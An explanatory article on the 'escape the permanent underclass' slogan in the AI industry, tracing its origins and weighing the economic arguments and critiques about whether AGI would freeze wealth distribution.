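# "Escape the permanent underclass": the claim that AGI will soon freeze the distribution of wealth, and its critics

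## What the slogan says and how it spread

"Escape the permanent underclass" is a half-joking slogan that spread on the social network X among people who work in and around the artificial intelligence industry. It usually takes the form "you have X years to escape the permanent underclass". The number of years is the speaker's estimate of how long AI models will take to automate almost all work, according to City Journal, an American policy magazine. After that, the reasoning goes, nobody can become rich by working, so anyone who isn't rich by then never will be.

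Most examples of the slogan are jokes. On 31 December 2025 Jayden Clark, who posts on X as @creatine_cycle, told followers that 2026 would be their year and that 2027 would be "welcome to the permanent underclass". Clark also discussed the subject in *Social Media Tribes, Algorithms and the Permanent Underclass, with Signulll*, an episode of Members of Technical Staff, a podcast Clark hosts about San Francisco tech culture. Pulsar, a company that sells analyses of social media posts, gives other examples in *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* One is an August 2026 post in which the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage told readers they were in the underclass because they were evidently not at the wedding of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund.

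It is harder to say how sincerely people believe the slogan. In Truex's *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers the industry, calls the idea "a meme and a hyperbole" and doubts that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. She also says that people in their twenties commonly give it as their reason for taking a job. Datastream's *The Permanent Grind Class* describes acquaintances who bring the subject up as a joke but have recently started working harder than ever before. Nic Carter, a partner at the investment firm Castle Island Ventures, went much further in a post quoted in Taylor's *Escape the Permanent Underclass* (2026). He predicted that the value of labour would collapse in "a few years max" and added that "everyone I know subscribes to it". Neither Carter's claim about his acquaintances nor Sun's impression comes from a survey, though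 Sun's rests on far more reporting. Both accounts do support the more limited claim that some people are changing their plans because of the idea, even though it is often treated as a joke.

### The argument in five claims

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the work people are now paid for, at least as well as they do it. AGI would not necessarily take over that work, since a machine might match a good accountant and still cost more than one. Full automation is the further state in which AI and robots do almost all paid work more cheaply than people.

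Capital means the things people have built for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, and also the money that can buy them. A country's income divides into a labour share, which workers receive as wages, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of capital. If a country earns $100 and $60 is wages, the labour share is 60 per cent and the capital share is 40 per cent. The two shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one can rise only if the other falls. Wages can still rise while the labour share falls if total income grows fast enough.

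The fullest short statement of the theory comes from Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, an essay that *The New York Times* published under the title *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*. People have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labour. Then everyone freezes in their current class. The rich put superintelligent machines to work for them, and everyone else becomes unemployable, "left to live off welfare scraps". Taken apart, that makes five claims:

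1. **AI will soon do nearly all paid work.** This covers physical work as well as office work, and "soon" means years, not generations.
2. **Income will then go to the owners of capital.** Employers who can rent a cheaper and better machine have no reason to pay wages, so the labour share falls towards zero.
3. **Relative positions will stay fixed.** With no wages to save and no start-up to found, people lose the usual ways of moving up. The result is lock-in, a state in which people's relative wealth and power no longer change much, whatever they do.
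4. **Property will stay secure and worth having.** Shares bought in 2026 help their owner only if governments and courts still honour them after AGI, and if money still buys things that people want.
5. **So each person should use the remaining years to get rich.**

The first four are predictions and the fifth is advice. People who repeat the slogan seldom state the fourth, although the advice is useless without it. The advice also works only if a few years of extra effort can move a person across the line, which none of the predictions implies.

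*the permanent underclass*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI researchers, explains how the second claim leads to the third. It argues that having more money does not guarantee better results today. Talented people with little capital sometimes beat rich companies, and start-ups depend on this. Once AI labour is cheaper than human labour and anyone can buy more of it at will, the post continues, results will depend directly on money, and talent will no longer make up for a lack of it. Because work is now the main way people change class, class positions will become more fixed when work stops paying. The post advises readers to accumulate as much capital as possible now, as the slogan does, but also to become very good at social games, because connections and status will still be scarce when goods are not. So even someone who accepts the whole prediction need not conclude that money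 is the only way out.

Versions of the theory differ on how bad life in the underclass would be. Datastream reports a variant in which the losers fight over bread in a wasteland. The LessWrong author expects some regular payment from governments or companies, and compares it to *dibao*, China's system of cash transfers to the poor, which covered 75 million people at its peak in 2011. Taylor argues that the underclass would be permanent because workers with no labour to withhold cannot strike, which is how earlier generations of workers improved their position. A person could be much better off than today in absolute terms and still be stuck at the bottom for good. Whether that calls for desperate measures depends on whether the person fears poverty itself or having no way to rise.

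Looser uses of the phrase drop AGI altogether. IT之家's *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人：AI不会制造“永久底层阶级”* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, defines the underclass as people who failed to get into a leading AI laboratory or didn't use the newest AI tools to advance their careers. Taylor worries that people who don't pay for good AI tools now will be unable to afford the better ones later. Pulsar found the phrase applied to Americans who missed the cheap mortgages available before 2022, and found cryptocurrency sellers using it as a sales pitch. Only the AGI version includes an argument for why falling behind would be permanent.

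### From the 1960s to the AI boom

The word "underclass" is much older than the slogan. michael-dean-k, in *Notes on the permanent underclass*, credits it to the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal's 1963 book *Challenge to Affluence* and connects it with the fear that automation would destroy common jobs. Sun also traces its popularity in America to the 1960s, when it described factory workers left behind by the postwar automation boom. The new slogan, by contrast, is addressed to people who still have good jobs.

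The deadline comes from a more recent source, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay forecasting very fast progress in AI, with 2027 as its best-known date. Retellings tend to exaggerate the forecast. According to Pocket Democracy's blog post *Silicon Valley is bracing for a permanent underclass* (2026), Aschenbrenner predicted that AI would match or exceed people in nearly all cognitive tasks by 2027. Pulsar quotes a narrower prediction, that models "will be able to do the work of an AI researcher/engineer". Extending that forecast from one occupation to all paid work requires assuming that automated researchers would quickly produce AI that can do everything else. Pulsar could find no public post in which Aschenbrenner used the phrase "permanent underclass", yet he became its mascot. When his fund lost billions of dollars in the summer of 2026, one user on X wrote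 "Welcome back to the permanent underclass".

The economic half of the theory appeared at the end of 2024, in an essay by the writer L Rudolf L on capital and human ambition after AGI. Scott Alexander, a widely read Bay Area blogger, replied almost at once in Astral Codex Ten with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. He gave several reasons for doubting the prediction, but also raised the personal question of how a smart person might end up among the owners if it came true, and found little better advice than "be rich" and "don't be poor".

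According to Pulsar, technologists and executives took up the phrase in conversation, internal emails and group chats during 2025. Before then, it had appeared occasionally online as shorthand for inequality, with no particular link to AI. The programmer and writer swyx was already calling it a persistent piece of "gallows humor" in *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, an undated essay from about the time investors valued the AI company Anthropic at $183 billion. Kyle Chayka's 2025 *New Yorker* column, *Will A.I. Trap You in the "Permanent Underclass"?*, then introduced the phrase to readers outside the industry. According to Moneywise's summary, Chayka treated it as material for meme accounts that had grown out of Aschenbrenner's essay.

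Alexander later proposed a different origin for the slogan. In January 2026, his Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* named three articles as the inspiration, by "Laine" (L Rudolf L), "Bear" (the blogger Philosophy bear) and "Trammell/Dwarkesh" (the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel). Philosophy bear's *Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore* is about the opposite danger, that capitalists might become redundant as well, and Trammell and Patel's essay is about inequality under full automation. The dates do not fit Alexander's account very well. Philosophy bear's essay came out on 8 November 2025, near the end of a year in which the industry had been using the slogan, and Trammell and Patel's came out on 29 December, after the slogan had appeared in *The New Yorker*. Only L Rudolf L's essay is early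 enough to have inspired the slogan, though the other two gave people better arguments for what they were already saying.

In early 2026 the heads of AI companies added to the alarm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned in a January essay of "an unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass'". He worried that this group would start with people of lower intellectual ability and grow as AI overtook more of the population, whereas the slogan separates people by how much they own. According to City Journal, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI predicted a few weeks later that within a year machines would take over most professional work done at a computer.

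Sun's *New York Times* essay followed on 30 April 2026, and it is the most thorough reporting on the subject. In jasmi.news' *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she says she spent two and a half months on it and interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists, policy experts and policymakers. She found that people in the industry expressed more extreme worries about jobs in private, then "suddenly became optimists once I turned on the mic". This makes it hard to read the fear as a sales pitch for powerful AI, since people making a sales pitch would express more fear in public, but it doesn't make the fear correct. Sun reports that most economists and AI experts do not expect the permanent underclass, and she told Truex that she was describing a belief, not endorsing it.

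The phrase then reached politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in June that technology executives were predicting a permanent underclass, and called for a wealth tax and a tax on AI data centres. Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the idea in September as an absurd and gloomy fantasy, IT之家 reported. In December, 格隆 (2026) used Sun's essay to introduce the phrase to Chinese readers in *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is going round Silicon Valley"), and asked why the elite were so sure that AI would hurt only ordinary people.

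### Who repeats it, and how much they think is enough

Those who talk most about escaping are doing very well by most people's standards. Alexander describes them as well-off people in Silicon Valley who fret about not being even richer. When Sun's essay spread on Instagram, one of the two most common replies was that America already has an underclass and the tech workers were just finding out they could join it. Sun argues that they worry because highly educated people never expected to be vulnerable, and software engineers, who were earning six-figure salaries at 22, now see layoffs around them.

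They also see what their neighbours earn. Swyx cites researchers at one Meta laboratory who earn $500,000 a year while colleagues at another receive more than $25 million. In May 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, expressed this resentment in a viral post on X. Das estimated that roughly 10,000 people who had worked at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia could now retire, and wrote that the rest, on less than $500,000, could work all their lives and "never get there". The article *Is 500k in SF the permanent underclass* (2026), which quotes the post, describes talk of a permanent underclass as both a meme and a warning. In a passage that Moneywise quotes, Das also described a malaise among many in tech, who ask why they should work at all for "peanuts". This suggests that some of the distress is about a boom that has already made other people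 rich, and would exist without any theory of AGI.

Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old founder, told Sun that sooner or later a new model "eats all software" or a robot learns to do all physical labour, so this year may be a person's last chance to take part in innovation. The same thinking also leads people to join AI companies. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Sun that people take jobs building technology they find distasteful because they expect few opportunities to make money in the future. Qureshi, introducing a later interview with Sun, says one motive of researchers who build advanced AI is to keep themselves out of a permanent underclass.

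The only figures in circulation for how much money escape would take are anecdotal. Datastream describes asking around and finding that $10 million seemed to be the minimum. One friend said more than $20 million, because a private school built around AI charges over $75,000 a year. Another wanted $50 million, so that parents and siblings could each have a home. These few answers come from one person's friends and are based mostly on current house prices and school fees. Nobody in the account worked out how large a fortune would have to be, or what it would have to consist of, to keep its owner secure in an economy where human labour is worth nothing.

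## The case that owners of capital will dominate after AGI

The slogan's economic argument comes from a December 2024 essay by L Rudolf L, who was replying to people who say that money won't matter after AGI. The essay assumes what he calls labour-replacing AI, which is close to full automation and leaves human work with almost no market value. He argues that money would still exist in such an economy. However much the economy produces, the amount is finite and has to go to someone, and many separate parties trading with one another would need prices. Only a single AI system that planned everything could do without prices.

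### Money and talent

The argument starts from the observation that a rich person today can easily buy factories and data centres but finds it surprisingly hard to buy the work of the best people. The main example in L Rudolf L's essay is Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos started in 2000, when he had $4.7 billion. It is two years older than SpaceX and now employs almost as many people. By Rudolf's account it also had much more money for most of that time, yet SpaceX got far ahead of it. A commenter under the essay disputes this, saying that SpaceX never had less money if one counts its investors and contracts. If so, the comparison proves little, but the essay also gives other examples. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. Venture capitalists pay very high prices for part of a company that is just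 a few people and an idea, which would make no sense if they could easily hire other people to get the same results.

Talent is hard to buy partly because it is hard to recognise. Investors usually notice a brilliant researcher only after a famous result, when other employers want to hire them too. Many of the best people also care about things other than pay. A mathematician, for example, may work only on problems that seem beautiful. Hiring can also fail because a good founder may make a poor employee.

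AI removes most of these difficulties, mainly because people can copy it. Employers might still struggle to tell which model is best. But once an AI system has proved to be an outstanding researcher, anyone with enough money for the chips can run one copy or a thousand. Competition between copies pushes the price down, and an AI mathematician will check tedious code if its owner wants. Money would then buy results far more reliably than it does today.

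### Power without work

Work gives people power as well as income, and L Rudolf L thinks losing the power would be more serious. The usual answer to mass unemployment is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, but he asks why states would keep paying it.

Under feudalism, a ruler did best by extracting as much as possible from illiterate peasants and spending much of it on war. After the Industrial Revolution, a strong state needed skilled workers, and therefore schools. It also needed prosperous customers and scientists with enough freedom to do good work. Even a government that cared nothing for its people had reasons to invest in them. Workers could strike, soldiers could threaten a coup, and citizens could truthfully say that money spent on them would make the country stronger in ten years.

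If AI runs the economy and the army, the state loses those reasons to look after its people. Money it spends on them is money it can't spend on the AI that keeps it ahead of its rivals. L Rudolf L expects people to become irrelevant rather than exploited as they were under feudalism, since they would have nothing worth extracting. Democracy is the best protection he can find, because it gives people a say whether or not anyone needs their work, but he points out that only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

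He then goes through the ways in which outsiders have risen to wealth or influence:

- **Founding a company** is easier now than it used to be, because AI tools let a small team do more. Later, a venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI and never look for a human founder.
- **Science** will probably close to human achievement within a few years, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer.
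- **Ideas** may stay open a little longer. Keynes and Hayek owed their influence to worldviews as much as to technical results, and moral judgement is part of what readers look for. But AI could produce so many ideologies that no single one stands out, and founders of new religions would have the same problem.
- **Military conquest** has not brought an outsider to great power since Napoleon. AI might make coups easier or harder.
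- **Politics** should hold up best. Most voters will probably want a human in the job, and politicians make the rules about what AI may do.

In the best case, society resembles Norway with AI in the place of oil, but is richer, more unequal and much more static. Everyone lives well, but nobody without capital can affect the wider world. People are important because of what their families did before AGI, and he imagines someone explaining that an uncle was once "technical staff at OpenAI". In a worse case, AI trillionaires hold almost unchecked power over a society in which status is inherited. In the worst, competing states and companies keep moving resources from people to AI until humanity dies out.

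Poverty is not his main worry. He calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners, the gift would be equivalent to $500,000 for every person on Earth once their fortunes had doubled 16 times. That is roughly a 70,000-fold increase, but an economy that doubled every few months would reach it within a few years. He doubts, however, that governments would choose to even out wealth itself, and cites Walter Scheidel's history of inequality.

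L Rudolf L later added a note saying many readers had misunderstood the essay. Some took "capital" to mean only money, when it also includes data centres and factories. Others thought the essay was mainly about inequality between people. He is mainly concerned about the position of humanity as a whole, because he expects that society will have less reason to care about people and that those who already hold power will be harder to remove. The slogan is based on the part of the essay about personal wealth and omits most of this broader concern.

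The essay gives good reasons to think money would be more useful after AGI, but much less reason to think the people who start with it would keep the same share, since one rich owner could still lose out to another.

### Christiano's forerunner

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had looked at that question ten years earlier in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014). He noted that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on today's world, and asked whether AI would change that.

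Christiano started with a deliberately naive model, in which whoever controls resources today also controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow. People who reinvest everything keep their share of the world, and people who spend gradually lose theirs. Eventually the most patient own nearly everything and the shares stop changing. The real world has never worked like this, and his explanation is that the most important resource is people, whom the owners of capital cannot control from one generation to the next. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of the world's income, because most income is paid as wages. Governments tax that income, and when the owner dies, the heirs and managers want different things.

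Cheap machine intelligence could close each of these leaks. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the world's resources would also own about 1 per cent of its machine workers and collect their earnings. The owner could also design a machine manager that had exactly the same values and never needed to retire. Redistribution might weaken too, if machines that shared their owners' values gained political representation. Christiano concluded that machine intelligence might cause "a substantial crystallization of influence", which he thought plausible but far from certain. By influence he meant control by particular values, and he was especially worried that much of it might pass to machines with values alien to ours.

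### Complements and substitutes

Trammell and Patel give the economic version of the argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, unless a war or a spendthrift heir intervenes. Trammell and Patel think this will probably be true in the future, although they think Piketty was wrong about the past.

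Trammell and Patel think capital and labour have so far been complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. When the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less, while hands become scarce and wages rise. Inequality that came from accumulation therefore corrected itself. They cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. They also note that among the most technically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have a smaller share of income going to capital. And inventors mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that firms are short of labour.

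Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, firms respond by using σ per cent more capital per worker. When σ is constant, technology is otherwise unchanged, and competition pays capital and labour what each adds to output, the textbook result is:

capital income ÷ labour income changes in proportion to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

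K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose owners start with one third of national income, or $1 for every $2 of wages, and capital per worker then grows 100-fold. With σ = 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to wages falls to a hundredth of its starting value, or 1 cent for every $2 of wages. With σ = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises tenfold, to $10 for every $2 of wages.

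| σ | Capital share afterwards | Output per worker | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.5% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | about 83% | 16 times | 4 times |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | about 98% | 34 times | unchanged |

So a value of σ above 1 does not by itself make workers poor. With σ = 2 they get a much smaller share of a much larger income, and their wages quadruple. Wages stop rising only when machines can replace people perfectly. They fall if those machines then get cheaper, because no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs. Trammell and Patel's argument does not require wages to fall. They use "full automation" to mean that producing the things people value no longer requires labour, and they accept that people might still work and even earn very high wages. Their case for a capital share near 100 per cent is therefore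 less extreme than the slogan's picture of people whom nobody will employ.

The 77 studies measured σ in an economy where machines needed people, but Trammell and Patel expect AI to change σ. If labour remains a bottleneck for some important goods, they say, even an unprecedented rise in productivity could increase labour's share of income. Once robots and computers remove the last bottleneck, robots stay useful however many there are, and their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. The argument depends almost entirely on whether AI removes that last bottleneck, and data from before AGI cannot show that it will.

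### Why the ranks would freeze

A high capital share explains why owners would be rich but not why others couldn't join them. A hypothetical example shows how wages affect mobility. A has $1 million and B has $10,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. Both earn a 5 per cent return and reinvest all of it.

Suppose A has $1 million, B has $10,000, and both reinvest a 5% annual return. If B also saves $50,000 a year from wages, then after 20 years A has about $2.65 million and B has about $1.68 million, so the ratio of their wealth has fallen to about 1.6 to 1. Without the wages, B ends up with about $26,500, and the ratio is still 100 to 1. Even this overstates B's wealth, because it assumes B can pay for food and rent without spending the returns, which are only $500 in the first year.

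The example assumes that both earn the same return. L Rudolf L also argues that all fortunes will grow at the same rate, because everyone will have roughly equally good AI investment advice, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns, because some investments have fixed costs and others are open only to large investors. They also expect returns far above 5 per cent, since an economy of machines that build machines could grow very quickly. If A's wealth grows by 32 per cent a year and B's by 30 per cent, A goes from having 100 times as much as B to about 215 times as much in 50 years.

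In their model, positions near the top could still change for generations, because a rich person who spends freely will fall behind one who saves. Over time, nearly everything goes to those who were rich at the start and also saved the most. Positions at the bottom would hardly change, because someone with almost no capital cannot catch up by saving the return on it.

### Who owns what

Income inequality after automation would depend on who owns capital when automation arrives and what kind they own. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini ever recorded for a country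 is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

People own different mixes of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is a poor asset to own in an automated economy. They argue that it doesn't help to make chips, robots or energy, and that very rich people won't compete to buy it. Most of the price pays for an ageing building or for being near other people, and they expect both to matter less. Land itself is a smaller part, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Their argument about houses depends on future tastes, so it is less certain than their figures on who owns what.

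Company shares should benefit more, but few people own many of them. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for publicly traded shares at well over 0.9. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of them, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Many of the most promising firms are not publicly traded. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to firms whose value lies in secret technology, which large investors can pay experts to examine but small investors cannot. AI might make such firms easier to value, which would reduce small investors' disadvantage, but Trammell and Patel doubt that it would eliminate it.

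Inheritance would also matter more. Most people now save from their wages when young and live on the savings when old, and the capital they build up raises the next generation's pay. Without wages, young people would have nothing to save. A child's income would depend on how much the parents own per child and how much of it they hand over, and no longer on the skills and habits they pass on. AI entrepreneurs that somebody already owns would replace the human founders who now displace many old fortunes. A family that squandered its money could never earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect more rich people to use trusts that stop their heirs from spending it.

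Countries would face the same problem. For about 75 years poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because importing equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, that advantage disappears. Oil or minerals would help a few places, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

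### The people who are rich twice over

In *The End Of Upward Mobility* (2026), the inequality economist Branko Milanović and the historian Nils Gilman describe the people who seem safest today, a class they call "homoploutic", from the Greek for "same" and "wealth". Its members are in the top tenth for income from work, for income from capital and for total income. They make up about 3 per cent of Americans, compared with less than 1 per cent of Mexicans, and their share has grown steadily since the early 1980s.

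Their salaries protect them in a bad year on the stock market, and their investments protect them if they lose their jobs. The essay's Italian version, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell'intelligenza artificiale*, puts their income from capital at about $20,500 a person, or more than $80,000 a household, while 60 per cent of American families receive almost nothing from capital. Milanović and Gilman think AI is about to test this protection. If it removed the salaries, these households would lose much of their income but still be far better off than most. Many people who repeat the slogan earn the kind of salary that leads into this class but have not yet built up the investments.

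*Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, a post by Milanović on which the joint essay draws, describes a society of four classes. From bottom to top, they are a "surplus population" that lives on state benefits, service workers who fear that AI will replace them next, the homoploutic class, and extraordinarily rich "techno-lords". This picture does not require full automation, since two of the classes still earn wages. Milanović thinks the homoploutic class might even grow as its members use their salaries to buy shares in the most profitable firms.

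Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, also expects the capital share to rise. He reasons that production will use more capital per worker and that the rate of profit won't fall enough to offset this. This in effect assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above 1. Trammell and Patel think that was false in the past and expect it to become true only once AI can replace labour throughout the economy.

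Milanović disagrees with the slogan's implication that the ranks would then stay fixed. New technology could make older capital useless and leave some of today's owners poor. A surplus population of 15 or 20 per cent of the labour force would have plenty of time to plot rebellion, and an ambitious techno-lord might lead it against the others, as rivals did at the end of the Roman republic. He thinks AI would make rich societies more unequal and much less stable.

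## Objections to the prediction

Milanović doubts that the owners could keep their position, and other critics reject earlier steps in the argument. Some expect human work to keep much of its value, and others expect voters to tax the owners heavily. A third group accepts nearly all of the prediction but thinks the owners would lose too.

### Work may keep some of its value

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, came out ten days after Trammell and Patel's essay and argued that they had jumped to an extreme case. Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make machines better substitutes for people and so raise capital's share of income. But he thinks a share of 100 per cent requires much stronger assumptions than a share of 70 per cent.

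One way labour's share of income could vanish is through perfect substitution, where a machine can replace a person in every task in the economy. But a person could still earn what a machine costs for the same work, so Albrecht goes too far in saying that labour would then be worthless. Labour's share would vanish only as machines became very cheap or very numerous.

Capital could also pile up without limit until the income from it dwarfs wages. But investors keep adding machines only while the next one earns enough to cover depreciation, the value it loses each year, and a reward for waiting, since savers could spend the money now instead. Albrecht puts that reward at 3 to 5 per cent a year, and thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year, mostly because next year's model will be better. At 3 per cent, a $100,000 machine has to earn $33,000 in its first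 year to cover $30,000 of lost value and the $3,000 reward for waiting. If the return on one more machine ever falls below 33 per cent, the capital stock stops growing, and capital's share of income settles at perhaps 70 or 80 per cent. Fast progress raises the required return, because advances that help machines replace people also make last year's machines obsolete.

The hurdle is easier to clear than it looks. A robot that could build one copy of itself in a year would earn a return of about 100 per cent a year. When a chip loses value because a better one has arrived, the next $100,000 buys more computing than the last, so the amount of work that machines can do keeps growing. Albrecht is more convincing when he says that a shortage of land or energy could eventually push returns down. Even that would do little for workers, because the income would go to the owners of the land and energy.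 Trammell and Patel themselves expect nearly all income to go to the owners of natural resources in the very long run, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

The slogan doesn't need labour's share of income to reach zero. If the share going to owners rises from 40 to 80 per cent, total wages go from one and a half times capital income to a quarter of it. A worker could still save and rise then, but catching up with an existing fortune would be much harder. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, suggests that a labour share stuck below about 5 per cent would make little difference to who controls the future. So Albrecht's capital share of 70 or 80 per cent would leave some mobility, while 95 per cent would leave very little.

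Automation could still raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove that wages in a competitive economy are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. While labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages.

Albrecht says that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reached basically the same conclusion. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Krier's more general complaint that long-range forecasts pile up assumptions and people forget how fragile the whole structure is. The slogan combines four predictions. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being right and they were independent, all four would come true only 41 per cent of the time. They are probably linked, so the real figure would be higher, but no higher than the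 chance of the least likely prediction.

### Work that people want a human to do

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, argues that labour's share of income might stay high even if machines could do everything. In a June 2026 conversation with Trammell, hosted by Patel, Imas said that people value some goods and services partly because a human was involved. Imas calls these the relational sector, which extends well beyond performances such as ballet. For instance, software could fill in a doctor's insurance forms while patients paid extra to hear the diagnosis from a person.

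Imas described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human's print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with one artist. The experiment is evidence of a real preference for human work, but it covered a single product, and the preference weakened when there were 500 copies. Imas says economists don't have the data to tell how much people would pay to keep a human in other jobs, and declines to make a forecast.

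Trammell uses a simple model to show how much even a weak preference could matter. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work can never provide more than 1. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and its price falls accordingly. If L stays at 1, people spend 9 per cent of their income on human work when K is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. Machine-made goods become almost free, so nearly all the money goes to the one thing that is still scarce.

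Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same model to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend nearly everything on singers. Today people buy cars and smartphones, and the whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector is 1.1 per cent of American GDP. Time is also limited. Someone at a concert can't spend that evening on whatever machines offer, which will get better every year. And some rich people never feel they have enough capital. If they keep buying robots while everyone else hires dancers, they will end up with most of the wealth, and their tastes will determine labour's share.

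Trammell concludes that the demand for human work will probably slow the fall in labour's share but not reverse it, though he told Patel that it could go either way. The Mongolian example is a good reason not to assume that singers and doctors will preserve labour's share, but it is weaker evidence that they won't, because no past society had machines that could do everything else.

If AI makes skilled work cheap, profits may also move to the people who control whatever is scarce next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earth minerals. Workers would gain nothing from that, because these are all capital or natural resources. But their owners may not be the people who are rich today, so this is a better argument against the claim that wealth rankings will freeze than against the claim that labour's share of income will fall.

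### What the job figures show

Imas told Patel in June that "you really have to squint" to see any effect of AI in the Yale Budget Lab's analysis of American jobs. Even in software development, one of the most exposed occupations, the only sign was that hiring of junior developers was slightly below its earlier trend. Demand for senior developers had, if anything, risen.

Weak hiring of juniors would not prove that AI was the cause, because occupations exposed to AI may differ from others in ways that could also slow hiring. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists some of these differences, including how much firms over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work remotely, and how much tariffs affect the occupation.

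Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a study in which Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records. They found that adopting AI had no effect on earnings or hours, but the study predates the AI agents of 2026.

These findings don't rule out full automation later. Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data because businesses first had to change how they worked. The studies measure jobs, hours and earnings, so they also can't show whether the labour share is heading for 50 per cent or zero.

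### Voters may tax the owners

L Rudolf L's doubts about redistribution rest on *The Great Leveler*, Walter Scheidel's history of inequality. Scheidel found that large reductions in inequality came from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics, and almost never from deliberate political choice. L Rudolf L expects AGI to make countries and companies compete urgently for investors' money. Even if governments paid everyone a basic income, they would be unlikely to take wealth from the people whose capital they were competing for.

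Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard and start companies, an incentive that would be unnecessary after full automation. Voters also tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. Scheidel's evidence comes entirely from economies in which high taxes could discourage useful work, so it may exaggerate the difficulty of redistribution. But ordinary people in those economies could also strike, which they couldn't do after full automation.

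The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether democracy would survive. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from being able to cause destruction, and that many people might still have this power after they are no longer needed for production. They compare this to how people who no longer keep fit through physical work can go to the gym instead, but they don't say what the political equivalent of a gym would be.

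Capital can also leave the country. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its taxes, and all new investment then goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much capital after about a decade if the return is 5 per cent, and after a year if it is 100 per cent. Robot factories would also not need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would have to be global, and that a country that refused to join could soon outgrow all the others.

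Albrecht argues that even a global tax would fall on workers instead of savers, because savers can avoid it by spending their money instead of investing it. If savers require a 3 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on the net return means the machine in the earlier example must earn 36 per cent instead of 33. People then build fewer machines, so each worker has less equipment and wages fall. Trammell and Patel's argument requires capital to grow very readily when returns are good, and Albrecht points out that this would also make it shrink very readily when governments tax those returns.

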